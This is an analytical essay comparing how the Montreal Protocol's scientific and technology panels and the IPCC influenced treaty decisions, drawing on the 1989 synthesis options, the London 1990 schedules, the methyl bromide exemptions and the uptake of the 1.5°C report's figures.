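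The ozone system's reputation for speed comes from its short reports. The four-yearly science assessments are far slower. According to NOAA's timetable, work on the 2026 edition began in 2024 with a discussion paper and the choice of lead authors. The remaining authors joined in early 2025. The team wrote a rough draft by April and a first full draft by the end of July, which outside reviewers read in September and October. A second external review followed in April 2026, with the final draft due in June. The parties asked for the report in 2023 and will discuss it in 2027, a four-year process that is not much quicker than the IPCC's cycle.

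The review that Article 6 requires makes it hard for delegates to leave the subject off the agenda, and the people reading the report have the power to change the treaty's schedules. But the parties don't have to tighten the controls or follow the panels' advice.

This link is weaker in the climate treaties. Every five years the parties to the Paris Agreement review their collective progress, using IPCC reports among other inputs, but each country then sets its own target. The IPCC's timetable can also fail to match the treaty's, and governments have fought over the schedule for the IPCC's current, seventh cycle.

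### Two ways of setting out options

In 2010 the ozone science panel set out possible further controls in a table of "hypothetical cases" in its *Executive Summary*. The authors first projected future emissions from past and present levels. They then removed one source at a time and calculated the difference. These are some of the rows, with the units spelled out:

| Hypothetical measure | Reduction in ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine, added up over time | Greenhouse gas emissions avoided, 2011–2050 (CO2-equivalent) |
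|---|---|---|
| Capture and destroy the CFCs in existing equipment and foams in 2011 | 11% | 7.9 billion tonnes |
| Do the same in 2015 | 7.0% | 5.5 billion tonnes |
| Stop producing methyl bromide for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment after 2010 | 6.7% | 0.002 billion tonnes |
| End all HFC emissions after 2010 | 0% | Up to 170 billion tonnes |

The first two rows show the effect of delay. Old refrigerators and foams leak, so much of their CFC would already have escaped by 2015. Waiting four years would reduce the benefit by an estimated 30 per cent.

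Exporters and port authorities use methyl bromide to kill pests in traded goods, and the Protocol exempts this use from its controls. Ending this use would help the ozone layer by bringing the chlorine and bromine level back to its 1980 value a year and a half sooner, but it would do almost nothing for the climate.

HFCs show the reverse pattern, with zero in the ozone column and by far the table's largest number in the climate column. According to a note, this number depends heavily on how fast HFC use would otherwise grow, and the Protocol did not control HFCs at the time.

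The table doesn't include costs or cover whether all the CFCs in the world's old refrigerators could be collected in one year. Judging feasibility is TEAP's job. The table is still options-oriented because it lists the effect of each measure, and it meets the narrow test of neutrality because it contains no recommendations. The panel that produced it corresponds to the IPCC's Working Group I, but Working Group I doesn't assess ways of cutting emissions.

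The 2022 Summary for Policymakers from the IPCC's Working Group III compares dozens of options for cutting emissions in a single figure, from solar power to reducing food waste. The length of each bar shows how far the option could cut emissions in 2030, and the colours show the cost per tonne. The summary estimates that options costing $100 or less per tonne could cut global emissions by at least half of their 2019 level by 2030. Options costing less than $20 a tonne make up more than half of that estimated potential.

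The IPCC also sets out options, with their costs, but they match the decisions its readers can take less closely than the ozone panel's options do. Nearly every row of the ozone table names a substance or group of substances, and the parties control substances. A delegate could quickly turn the methyl bromide row into a proposed amendment. Climate negotiators can't adopt "solar power" at a conference, because building it depends on national energy laws, electricity grids, prices and thousands of investors. Better drafting by Working Group III could narrow this gap only a little, because the gap comes mainly from the climate problem itself and the kind of treaty governments have built around it.

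The ozone panel has worded its headings more cautiously over time. The 2010 summary had a section called "Options for Policy Formulation", whereas the 2018 assessment had a chapter of "Scenarios and Information for Policymakers" and the 2022 summary a section on "Policy-Relevant Scenarios and Information". The panel still did the calculations. The parties mentioned policy scenarios only briefly in the terms for 2022, as part of a topic on ozone and climate. For 2026 they made scenarios a separate item and asked the science panel to present the benefits of each, including how far it would speed up the recovery of the ozone layer.

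### The position at the end of 2026

According to NOAA, the science panel held the final author meeting for its 2026 assessment in Geneva in July. The parties had also requested the HFC-23 update that the panel and TEAP gave in Kigali in November, which the Ozone Secretariat's meeting papers list as a response to a decision from the year before. At the same meeting, the parties approved a new technology for destroying CFCs and HFCs. They have regularly asked TEAP for advice on such choices.

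The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties also changed how TEAP works. The committees on methyl bromide and on foams will now report every two years unless the parties need something sooner, and some technical meetings will be held in person less often. The parties are restructuring the committee on medical and chemical uses, and TEAP will present its yearly progress report online. In 2027 the mid-year working group, where governments question the panels' findings, will last four days instead of five as a trial. These changes save money and keep the ban on policy advice, but they slightly reduce the contact between experts and delegates. That contact is one of the system's more valuable parts if it is what makes TEAP's advice salient.

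### An option that stayed on the list

The methyl bromide row also shows how little one can infer from a good table. In 2010 the science panel calculated that ending the quarantine use would speed up recovery by 1.5 years. By comparison, it found that indefinitely continuing the critical uses, which TEAP's committee reviews, at the level approved for 2011 would delay recovery by only 0.2 years. The parties therefore had their most direct advisory procedure for critical uses, the smaller problem, while governments needed no exemption for quarantine use.

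Twelve years later the panel put the benefit of ending the quarantine use at two years and noted that earlier assessments had made the same point. The Protocol still allowed the use. The parties may have considered the figure and decided that protecting crops and trade from pests mattered more, or no delegation may have pressed the case. The mandates and assessments don't show which happened. To find out whether anyone acted on a report, or deliberately chose not to, researchers have to look at what governments proposed, cited and opposed when they met.

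## Ozone decisions traced back to the panels' reports

The ozone panels delivered their first reports months after governments had agreed to end CFC production by 2000, so the panels deserve less credit for the Montreal Protocol's best-known decision than its timing might suggest. They seem to have had more influence on decisions about two industrial solvents that the treaty didn't yet cover. Their influence on later decisions was mixed. The parties granted large exemptions for methyl bromide even though the expert committee had reported that alternatives existed for most uses, and they responded to a worrying finding about HFC-23 with a weak decision.

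### Two discouraging studies

In 1979, the Rand Corporation, a US research institute, and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences made the most serious early attempts to find out how far industry could do without CFCs. Both surveyed and interviewed people in industry, and the academy put a few industry experts on its committee. Rand concluded that the US could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent, whatever the price, while the academy's figure was 50 per cent. Edward Parson writes in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2002) that experts disagreed widely at the time, but that both studies supported the industry's position that cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous. He adds that people who wanted deeper cuts lacked the technical knowledge to argue back.

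The low figures partly reflected timing. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, by the sociologist Brian Gareau (2010), reports that the 1978 US ban on CFC aerosols dealt with about half of the country's CFC use, the half that was cheapest to replace. The remaining uses were harder to replace. Companies also had little reason to develop substitutes that no law required, and in 1981 two of the largest producers, DuPont and ICI, stopped their research on alternatives because of the cost. Until someone made companies try, surveys of what industry could do would have kept producing discouraging results.

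### What governments had agreed before the reports

The 1987 Protocol required cutting the main CFCs by about half. Over the next eighteen months the science became much more alarming. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter of Parson's book on the ozone treaty, follows two claims from 1985, one of extreme seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica and one of large losses worldwide. Scientists largely resolved both in the year after the Protocol, and calls to eliminate CFCs spread as a result. UNEP organised the panels somewhat hastily in late 1988, partly in response to this pressure to tighten the treaty.

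The parties first met in Helsinki in May 1989, two or three months before the panels' reports came out. Robert Watson, who co-chaired the science panel, told the delegates that the atmosphere contained about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, and that this would rise above 6 within a few decades even if every country obeyed the existing rules. UNEP's *Report Of The Parties To The Montreal Protocol* (1989) records that most delegations already supported a cut of at least 85 per cent in CFCs, and several wanted a complete phase-out before the end of the century.

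On 2 May the governments present adopted UNEP's *Helsinki Declaration on the protection of the ozone layer* (1989), agreeing to phase out the CFCs under the Protocol "as soon as possible but not later than the year 2000". The declaration wasn't legally binding, and UNEP's *Decision I/15* shows that the parties only took formal note of it. But the politicians involved treated the matter as settled. Hansard (1989) records a British minister telling Parliament in June that the governments in Helsinki had endorsed the European Community's call to eliminate CFCs by the end of the century. A year later, the president of the Helsinki meeting said that the political agreement to strengthen the Protocol dated from the week of the meeting.

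Others also supported the 2000 deadline. DuPont had publicly proposed it in 1988, according to Gareau. The head of UNEP, Mostafa Tolba, credited recent science and a frightened public, who he told the delegates wanted "action, not lip service" (Tolba 1989).

Given this order of events, the panels' reports can't have been the source of the 2000 deadline. The panels themselves could still have influenced it, because Watson was in the room and their members had been at work for about half a year. But most of what Watson presented came from expeditions and data analyses that would probably have reached governments without the panels.

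The declaration was much vaguer about other substances than about CFCs. Governments promised to phase out halons, which are used in fire extinguishers, and to "control and reduce" other important ozone-depleting substances, in both cases "as soon as feasible". They didn't name the other substances or set any dates. One candidate was methyl chloroform, a cheap solvent for cleaning metal and electronics, but governments hadn't yet agreed what to do about it. A Soviet expert at the meeting asked for the panel to examine it and recommend possible controls, and proposed that developed countries stop producing it by 1998.

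### Five options for the atmosphere

The four panels reported that summer, and their chairs helped combine the findings into a single document. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), dated 25 July, contained five "options" for controlling chlorine. For each, it gave the expected state of the ozone layer in 2050, the technical feasibility and the economic consequences. The November version, UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989), kept the same five cases and nearly the same numbers.

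| Option | CFCs | Solvents | Chlorine in 2050 (parts per billion) | Antarctic ozone hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the 1987 rules | No controls | About 8 | As bad as in 1989, or worse |
| 2 | Phase out by 2000 | No controls on methyl chloroform | About 6 | As bad as in 1989, or worse |
| 3 | Phase out by 2000 | Freeze methyl chloroform | About 4.5 | Similar to 1989 |
| 4 | Phase out by 2000 | Phase out methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride | About 3.5 | Unchanged |
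| 5 | Phase out by 2000, with fewer and milder substitutes | Phase out both | Slightly below the 1989 level of about 3 | Unchanged at first, possible recovery after 2100 |

The substitutes in the last row are hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also destroy ozone but do far less damage per kilogram than CFCs. Options 2 to 4 assume that HCFCs take over half of the market that CFCs would have had. Option 5 assumes they take a fifth, and that manufacturers choose less harmful ones.

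The second row would have shown delegates who were satisfied with the CFC phase-out in the Helsinki Declaration that it wasn't nearly enough. Moving from the existing rules to a complete phase-out lowers the chlorine level in 2050 by about 2 parts per billion. Also controlling the two solvents, which the Declaration had addressed only vaguely, lowers it by another 2.5.

This is surprising because methyl chloroform is a weak ozone destroyer and stays in the air for only about six years. But industry used so much of it that, according to the panels, it was already contributing about as much to ozone loss as each of the main CFCs. The calculation also assumed that, without government controls, emissions would grow by 3 per cent a year until 2050, to more than six times their 1986 level. Much of the apparent benefit of a freeze comes from that assumption, and the gap between options 2 and 3 would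 have been much smaller if the market for the solvent had stopped growing on its own.

All five options also assumed that every country would take part, which was far from true in 1989. None of them would have closed the ozone hole by 2050. The hole had appeared when chlorine was between 1.5 and 2 parts per billion, and the air already held so much long-lived CFC that chlorine would take many decades to return to that level under any policy.

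### What industry could give up

The panel on technology had to find out how much of this was possible. It counted a cut as feasible if substitutes or new processes could replace a chemical without substantially affecting the performance and reliability of the product. In July it found that the world could reduce its use of the five controlled CFCs by 95 to 98 per cent by 2000, and the figure in the November text was "at least 95 per cent". Ten years earlier, the academy's committee had thought half was the most the US could manage.

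The panel built the estimate from individual uses. Foam makers used 25 per cent of the world's CFCs, and they could cut their consumption by 60 to 70 per cent by 1993 and almost stop by 1995. Solvents for electronics and precision cleaning accounted for about 16 per cent, and all of these uses could end by 2000. Spray cans hardly needed CFCs any more, except for some medical products. Most of the use remaining after 2000 would be in cars, because vehicles built with CFC air conditioners would still be on the road. The panel expected these remaining uses to end within another five to ten years.

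The estimate depended on new chemicals that were still being tested for safety, with final results at least three years away. The economists added that the first 50 per cent of the cut would cost little or nothing overall, but that the last part might be very expensive. A phase-out in much less than ten years would force firms to scrap equipment early.

Carbon tetrachloride was easier to phase out. It was mainly used to make CFCs, and many countries had already given up its other uses because it is poisonous, so the panel thought those uses could end completely by 2000. It estimated that methyl chloroform could be cut by at least 90 per cent by then. The experts disagreed about halons. Most believed that better management and other fire protection would allow a phase-out by 2005, some wanted to wait for new chemicals before committing to that, and others thought it was too early to set any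 schedule.

### Governments edit the synthesis

The parties' working group took up the draft synthesis in Nairobi in late August. Victor Buxton of Canada, who had co-chaired the technology panel, chaired the session. Tolba opened it by presenting the panels' findings and then a set of proposals, which UNEP's *Final Report* (1989) of the session reproduces. He proposed ending CFC production by 2000, cutting consumption by 95 per cent by the same date and to zero by 2005, and adding methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride to the list of controlled substances.

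The proposal on consumption follows the technology panel's finding almost exactly, including the extra years for the last few uses. Several delegations saw no need for separate dates for production and consumption. Of those who wanted a faster phase-out than Tolba's, many proposed the Helsinki Declaration's deadline instead. The governments then dropped the panel's figure in favour of that deadline, a political commitment they had made in the spring.

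The delegates went through the synthesis point by point and had a drafting group rewrite it. Governments cannot edit the panels' own reports, but in 1989 they edited the document that most delegates were likely to read. The drafting group moved the five options to an appendix and labelled them "example scenarios", with a note that they were derived from the panels' findings and not summarised directly from their reports. Some delegations had objected to material that went beyond those reports, which probably explains the move, but others insisted that the final version keep the calculations for each option.

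Besides disliking the format, delegates from several developing countries complained that they hadn't been able to study the original reports and that only two experts from developing countries had worked on the economics. They also argued that substitutes cost much more than CFCs, so calling a phase-out technically feasible ignored who would pay for it. The July draft had discussed funding in its economics section but left it out of the conclusion about partnership between rich and poor countries. By November that conclusion stated that developing countries would need money to change their technology.

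These complaints were about legitimacy, and they didn't stop the process. The parties then created a fund to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs. India's representative in London said the amended treaty met many of her country's concerns about discrimination, and both she and China's representative promised to recommend it at home. Money and changes to the treaty text may have done more to win them over than any improvement in how they saw the reports.

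### What the parties adopted in London

The parties met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) gives the reduction schedules, which applied to developed countries. Developing countries had more time to comply.

| Chemical | Technology panel's judgement of what was feasible | Schedule adopted in London |
|---|---|---|
| The five original CFCs | Cut of at least 95% by 2000 | Cuts of 50% by 1995, 85% by 1997 and 100% by 2000 |
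| Carbon tetrachloride | 100% by 2000 | 85% by 1995 and 100% by 2000 |
| Methyl chloroform | At least 90% by 2000 | Freeze in 1993, then cuts of 30% by 1995, 70% by 2000 and 100% by 2005 |
| Halons | No consensus; most experts thought 100% by 2005 | 50% by 1995 and 100% by 2000, except for essential uses |

The two columns match only for carbon tetrachloride, so the parties did not simply adopt whatever the panel thought feasible. They went further than the panel's estimate on CFCs and halons, and stopped well short of it on methyl chloroform.

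The CFC row is the weakest evidence for the panels' influence, because ministers in Helsinki had already agreed to the deadline a year before the London meeting. Many developed countries in London wanted 1997, and the European Commission complained that it had accepted the slower schedule reluctantly. Two respected studies had once called what the ministers promised in Helsinki impossible. The panels' sector-by-sector account of how companies would manage may have given the parties more confidence to make that promise binding. This effect is plausible but would be hard to prove.

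The case for tracing decisions to the reports is stronger for the two solvents. Both were outside the treaty in 1989 and had control schedules by June 1990, and the synthesis had shown why they mattered and how far industry could cut them. But the idea of limiting them didn't start with the reports, since Watson had told the Helsinki meeting that strict limits on both would be necessary, and the Soviet expert had proposed limits on methyl chloroform.

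The parties bargained over methyl chloroform. Two days before the meeting, the European Community's position was a cut of only 50 per cent by 2000, according to Hansard (1990). One observer group in London thought production could stop by 1992. The parties agreed on 70 per cent by 2000, between the European position and the panel's 90 per cent. They also resolved to phase out the solvent as soon as possible and asked the technology panel to find the earliest feasible dates, in time for a decision by 1992.

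In 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol moved the final deadline for methyl chloroform from 2005 to 1996, and moved the deadlines for CFCs and carbon tetrachloride to 1996 as well. Halon production was to end in 1994. The panels' 1989 estimates had turned out to be cautious. For halons, this was partly because owners already held large stocks and never used most of what they bought on a fire. They could stop buying new halons long before chemists had a full set of replacements.

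### Why the technology panel worked

Parson attributes the contrast with 1979 first to who did the work. The technology panel's organisers decided that companies held most of the knowledge they needed. They set up a separate group for each major use of CFCs, such as refrigeration, foams and solvents, and recruited mainly from firms that used the chemicals. They excluded CFC manufacturers until the first assessment was complete, because negotiators distrusted those firms after years of obstruction. The panel's successor, TEAP, has kept much of this structure.

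Parson names three conditions for its success. The first is a problem that is hard but narrow. An electronics company that wanted to stop cleaning circuit boards with CFC-113 could try water, alcohol, plant-based solvents, or a manufacturing process that left nothing to clean. Few companies knew enough about all of these to choose well, so a group of specialists from several firms could find answers that none would have found alone.

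The members also need overlapping knowledge and opposed interests. A supplier of a new solvent has reason to exaggerate how well it works, but a rival supplier and two customers on the same panel will soon correct the exaggeration if they all understand the chemistry. Makers of substitutes generally wanted a faster change than the firms that would pay for it.

Finally, participants must have something to gain, but not so much that they spend their time manoeuvring against each other. For most companies, the main gain was help in complying with existing rules or ones they expected soon. The Protocol had just committed them to cutting CFCs by half, and tighter limits were clearly coming. Companies also learned where markets were going, and individual engineers got to work with the best people in their field.

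On this account, the panel reported on what was possible and also helped bring it about. Its members solved problems together, found further reductions in the process, and then persuaded others in their industries to try them. Parson thinks this was so effective that companies' own reductions stayed ahead of the legal requirements. The parties rarely disputed TEAP's conclusions, and critics called it too timid about as often as too bold.

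The comparison with 1979 is persuasive, because the country and the chemicals were the same and the estimates had at least roughly doubled. But more than the panel's design had changed. By 1989 scientists had explained the ozone hole, DuPont had promised to leave the CFC business and an international treaty was in force. Parson regards the treaty's existing cuts as crucial, since without them companies would have had little reason to lend their best engineers. That makes the panel's success partly a result of regulation. A similar panel in 1979 would probably have had trouble recruiting members.

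Parson's conditions also imply that companies that believe they can block further controls are likely to send less helpful people, which would make the resulting report weaker and easier to attack. The case of the next major chemical under the treaty roughly tested this prediction.

### Methyl bromide

Farmers inject methyl bromide into soil to kill pests before planting. In 1991 the US used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40 per cent of the world total, and roughly half of that was used on tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California. Methyl bromide releases bromine, which destroys ozone so efficiently that cutting use of the chemical was among the quickest ways to help the ozone layer. The parties added it to the treaty in 1992 but agreed only to a freeze. They also set up a committee under TEAP to assess the alternatives.

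This committee included the chemical's producers from the start. They had no alternatives to sell and therefore, as co-chair Jonathan Banks later pointed out, no business interest in finding any. Gareau, drawing on Parson's history, reports that manufacturers and many users fought to have the committee's first report, in 1994, conclude that there were no alternatives. Members accused each other of bad faith, and manufacturers attacked the report when it appeared. Leaders of the process said they had expected this kind of obstruction from CFC producers in 1989 but had never met it.

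The committee still produced findings, and the parties' decisions can be set beside them.

| Year | What the committee reported | What the parties decided for developed countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Most members thought a 50% cut by 2001 was feasible; others thought nearly everything or nearly nothing was | Cuts of 25% by 2001 and 50% by 2005 |
| 1997 | A 75% cut was feasible | Cuts of 50% by 2001, 70% by 2003 and 100% by 2005, except for critical uses |
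| 2003 | Feasible alternatives existed for strawberries and tomatoes | Large exemptions for the US for 2005 |

The 1997 decision was close to the committee's advice, and the parties tightened the schedule after the committee became more optimistic. This suggests that the committee influenced them, although the European and American governments were also arguing over the timetable for commercial reasons, because each was wary of giving the other's farmers an advantage.

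After that the exemptions became the main dispute. In 1998 the committee reported alternatives for 95 per cent of uses, but the US still asked for large exemptions for 2005, when the phase-out was due. When the parties refused at their November 2003 meeting in Nairobi, the American delegate warned that the outcome "could shatter the fragile coalition" in the US that supported international environmental agreements. Gareau reads this as a threat to leave the treaty. The parties eventually allowed American growers almost 10,000 tonnes, about two fifths of total US use in 1991.

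The approved amounts then fell. The US received a little over 5,000 tonnes for 2007, when the next largest exemption was 700 tonnes for the European Union. Other countries gave the chemical up faster, so the American share of all exemptions rose from almost half in 2005 to more than 90 per cent in 2009. These figures don't measure how much the committee had trimmed from the original requests. That would require comparing the amount each government requested with the amounts the committee recommended and the parties approved. If the parties usually accepted the committee's reductions, its influence was considerable even in years when the approved total was large.

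### Gareau's criticism

Gareau explains the delay by arguing that the success with CFCs had depended on profit. The largest CFC producers accepted strict rules once it was clear that they could expect to dominate the market for substitutes. Nobody had such an opportunity with methyl bromide. American growers feared losing sales to China and other competitors, and the US government defended them.

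Gareau also objects to the test for exemptions. A CFC use could qualify only if it was critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. For methyl bromide, it was enough that losing the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption", a standard that applies to particular growers and leaves much of the judgement to their own government. The US supported its case with results from particular growing areas and research that the California Strawberry Commission had helped to fund. Other economists concluded that growers would bear only a fraction of the costs the US claimed, and that a phase-out would benefit society as a whole. On Gareau's account, the exemption language allowed the US to set aside the committee's more general finding.

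This criticism has reasonable replies. The market test is only half of the rule. The user must also have no feasible alternative, which is a technical question the committee can examine crop by crop. An alternative that works in most places may fail in a particular soil or climate, so local evidence isn't necessarily a trick. The exemptions also shrank quickly, and the science panel's 2010 estimate of a 0.2-year delay suggests that by then they mattered little for the ozone layer. Gareau was describing a serious delay, but the treaty recovered from it.

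Gareau and Parson agree on most of the facts about methyl bromide. Both describe a committee whose members had too little interest in finding alternatives, which is when Parson expected an assessment to fail. The case therefore supports Parson's conditions. It also supports Gareau's broader warning, because most of those conditions concern the commercial interests around a chemical. The organiser of a panel can choose its members and balance them against each other, but cannot easily give a producer a new product to sell.

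### HFC-23

The parties acted quickly on HFC-23, the greenhouse gas whose levels in the air didn't match countries' reports. The gas is mainly an unwanted by-product of making another refrigerant. The parties asked TEAP and the science panel for an update and, the following year, adopted a decision at the meeting where they received it.

The panels provided evidence that governments couldn't have supplied from their own files. A country's report on its factories can be wrong by accident or on purpose, and measurements of the air provide an independent check. Without those measurements, the parties would have had no discrepancy to discuss. The decision also led to more analysis by the science panel, so the finding will probably return to the agenda.

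It changed little else. Data sharing stayed voluntary, and the plans for new monitoring stations stalled. It isn't clear whether the parties thought the evidence too uncertain for stronger measures or found the subject too awkward. Better measurements could eventually point to particular countries, whose governments would be among those asked to approve the measurements. Another report might bring action if the obstacle was uncertainty, but if it was awkwardness, the report would make the problem clearer without making anyone more willing to act on it.

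Low salience doesn't explain the weak outcome well, because the parties had asked for this information and received it in time for a decision. The panels' procedure worked much as its designers intended. This suggests that a prompt answer to a well-chosen question has less effect on decisions when it may embarrass some of the parties that asked.

### How far meeting records can go

A dated record can rule out some explanations, as the Helsinki Declaration does for the 2000 deadline. Showing that a report caused a decision takes more evidence. The best clue is a detail that is unlikely to have come from anywhere else, especially if it survives the negotiations. The 95 per cent in Tolba's proposal was such a detail, but it did not survive them.

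Citations are weak evidence that the panels' reports influenced a decision. The London schedules open with a statement that the parties acted on the basis of the assessments required by Article 6. But the treaty obliged the parties to consider those assessments, so they would have written much the same sentence even if the reports had changed no one's mind.

Comparing chemicals within the treaty is more informative, because the parties and the basic procedure stay roughly the same. Expert committees assessed CFCs, methyl chloroform and methyl bromide and reported to the same governments, but the results were very different. The panels' design alone can't explain those differences. These comparisons are less useful for judging how the parties would have managed without panels, because every chemical in the treaty had one.

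The records also don't show influence that required no formal decision. An engineer who learned about water cleaning in a TEAP committee could change a factory's production line the next year without any delegate proposing anything. Parson's account suggests this happened often, so tracing only formal decisions probably understates what the technology panel achieved.

UNEP's minutes usually attribute positions to "some delegations" or "several delegations". They show that support for controls on methyl chloroform grew between Helsinki and London, but not which governments changed their minds, or whether anyone did so after reading the synthesis. A delegate may have arrived with instructions from a minister who had never heard of the panels. Researchers have to ask the people who were there to find out.

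## Climate decisions traced back to the IPCC's reports

The IPCC's findings appear in the goals governments set and in the rules for counting emissions, sometimes with the exact figures. They rarely appear in decisions on specific measures, such as closing coal plants or setting standards for steelworks. The ozone panels did much of their work on such measures. Judging the IPCC's influence therefore requires looking at both goals and measures, since measures alone would understate it and goals alone would hide the main difference between the two systems.

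### The 1990 report and the climate convention

Working Group III finished its first report in June 1990, the month the ozone treaty's parties met in London. The group's chairman, Frederick Bernthal, wrote in the IPCC's *Policymaker Summary of Working Group III* that the task was "technical, not political". The group had to lay out the options and the facts behind them, and governments would choose. He conceded that the information might favour one option over another.

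The summary went further than this introduction. Governments agreed in it that industrialised countries should adopt domestic measures to limit climate change, and that talks on a framework convention should begin as soon as possible after the IPCC finished its report. They wanted the convention to contain general principles and obligations and attract as many countries as possible. The UN General Assembly opened negotiations that December, and the 1992 treaty fits this description well.

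The idea of a convention predated the IPCC's report. In December 1988, the General Assembly had asked for possible elements of one in the resolution that endorsed the new IPCC. The report more plausibly influenced when the talks began and what delegates took for granted. Working Group I was "certain" that human emissions were raising greenhouse gas concentrations. It calculated that holding concentrations of the long-lived gases at their current level would require immediate emissions cuts of more than 60 per cent. Governments that had accepted those findings would have found it awkward to open the talks by asking whether there was a problem.

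The report contributed much less to decisions on specific measures. In November 1989, ministers meeting in Noordwijk in the Netherlands had asked whether countries could feasibly cut carbon dioxide by, for example, 20 per cent by 2005. The following June, Bernthal listed the question as unfinished. The summary recommended cleaner energy and better forest management, but stated that nobody had yet assessed the costs, technical feasibility or market potential in detail. The ozone technology panel had answered the equivalent question about CFCs for each use in less than a year.

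The 1992 convention contains no binding percentage cut. A better answer from the IPCC might not have changed that, because the US government opposed binding targets throughout the talks. The IPCC also faced a far harder question than the one about CFCs, since energy use accounted for almost half of the extra warming effect from human activities.

### The 1.5°C report

The 2015 Paris conference adopted the 1.5°C aim before it requested most of the science. The climate publication Carbon Brief notes in its April *Q&A* (2026) that the IPCC's fifth assessment, from 2013 and 2014, has received credit for informing the Paris temperature goal. That credit is only partly deserved, because small island states had campaigned for 1.5°C since about 2009 and the fifth assessment found few studies of how to reach it. The conference's decision therefore invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on the impacts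 of 1.5°C of warming and on emission pathways that would limit warming to that level. Many of TEAP's reports were also requested by decisions.

Governments approved the IPCC's Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C in October 2018. Its best-known finding, based on computer models of the economy and the climate, is that global CO2 emissions fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050 in pathways that hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no temporary overshoot. Net zero means that removals from the air balance whatever people still emit. For 2°C, emissions fall by about 25 per cent by 2030 and reach net zero around 2070.

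The 2050 date follows from fairly simple arithmetic. Warming depends roughly on the total CO2 people have ever emitted, so any temperature limit implies a remaining CO2 budget. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the IPCC estimated the budget at 580 billion tonnes from the start of 2018, when the world was emitting about 42 billion tonnes a year. At that rate it would last 14 years. If emissions fell in a straight line to zero, they would average half that rate and the budget would last about 28 years, until the mid-2040s. Emissions in the modelled scenarios can reach zero slightly later, partly because many of the scenarios include removing CO2 from the air afterwards.

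The report had a poor diplomatic reception, although its numbers fared better. At the Katowice climate conference two months later, the US, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the parties "welcome" it, so the parties welcomed only its "timely completion".

| Decision | What governments adopted | Link to the IPCC's findings |
|---|---|---|
| UK law, June 2019 | Net zero by 2050, replacing an 80% cut | Ministers asked their climate advisers for a new target a week after the report came out |
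| New Zealand law, November 2019 | A 24–47% cut in methane from livestock and waste by 2050, and net zero for other gases | The report gave 24–47% as the typical range for global agricultural methane |
| Glasgow climate conference, 2021 | Recognition that 1.5°C requires a 45% cut in CO2 by 2030 and net zero around mid-century | Same figures and base year as the report |
| Dubai climate conference, 2023 | Recognition that 1.5°C requires cuts in all greenhouse gases of 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, from 2019 levels | Updated figures from the sixth assessment |

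New Zealand's methane target is the clearest example, because a range as specific as 24 to 47 per cent is unlikely to match the IPCC's by coincidence. It also shows that policymakers can adopt a number without its original meaning. The IPCC's range describes the spread of results across global models, not how much New Zealand's farmers could cut. In October 2025 the government announced that it would lower the target to 14 to 24 per cent.

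The IPCC gave Britain a reason to revisit its climate goal. The country's national advisers then assessed its buildings, vehicles, farms and factories to judge whether net zero by 2050 was feasible and what it would cost. The IPCC had not done this work, which was closer to TEAP's.

Net zero was already a policy goal before 2018. The Paris Agreement aimed to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and Sweden set a 2045 target in 2017. The 2018 report made the date more precise and probably helped the goal spread. More than a hundred countries have since announced net-zero targets.

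In Glasgow, though, the parties recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a 45 per cent cut in CO2 emissions from 2010 levels by 2030, without saying which countries would make it. The schedules the ozone treaty's parties adopted in London bound each developed country to its own cuts. Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels were higher in 2025 than in 2010, so the 45 per cent cut is now far out of reach.

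### The emission-inventory guidelines

Treaty rules directly adopt the methods that the IPCC's task force writes for calculating national emissions. The rules that the parties to the Paris Agreement settled in Katowice require every country to use the IPCC's 2006 guidelines, and later versions once the parties agree to them. The earlier Kyoto Protocol of 1997 also relied on methods that the IPCC had accepted.

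The basic method is to multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor. Suppose a country burns 1,000 tonnes of diesel and has no detailed data of its own. The guidelines give a default energy content of 43 terajoules for that amount of fuel and a default factor of 74.1 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule, so the country reports about 3,190 tonnes of CO2. Countries with better information use national factors or more detailed models.

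Here the IPCC works much as the ozone panels do. Governments must report, they need a common method, and the question is narrow enough for specialists to settle. The IPCC's technical choices can still affect policy. For example, countries count the CO2 from burning wood as a loss of forest carbon where the trees grew, so a power station that burns imported wood adds nothing to its own country's energy emissions.

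The procedure is still running while much else at the IPCC has stalled. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), experts reviewed a draft report on short-lived pollutants that affect the climate in February 2026, and authors were preparing another on carbon removal and storage. But the treaty's parties still decide what becomes binding. The IPCC adopted a refinement of the 2006 guidelines in 2019, and in 2021 the parties left its use voluntary.

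A rule for counting emissions doesn't cut them, so the guidelines matter less than the solvent controls adopted in London. But they show that governments will adopt an IPCC text directly into treaty law when they have asked for it and can use it unchanged.

### Parson's criticism of Working Group III

Edward Parson attributed TEAP's success to focused problems and engineers with something to gain, and he thought Working Group III had neither. In a 2002 article in Issues in Science and Technology, he praised the IPCC's work on atmospheric science but called its assessments of ways to cut emissions "broad, diffuse, and technically uneven". Large teams wrote chapters on wide themes. Their members came mainly from universities, research institutes, governments and campaign groups, and hardly anyone from industry took part. Rounds of documented review slowed the work. Governments then negotiated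 the summary, so they controlled the part that most people read.

Parson proposed dividing the climate problem into pieces small enough for TEAP-style groups. His candidates included:

- efficiency in steel, chemicals and paper production
- the fuel economy of cars
- household appliances
- the capture of carbon from fossil fuels
- industrial gases such as HFCs

He left out solar cells and gas turbines because a technical advance could give one company a decisive advantage, and its engineers would then keep quiet. He thought the groups would have to work outside the IPCC because he expected them to need independence, confidential meetings and control of their own text.

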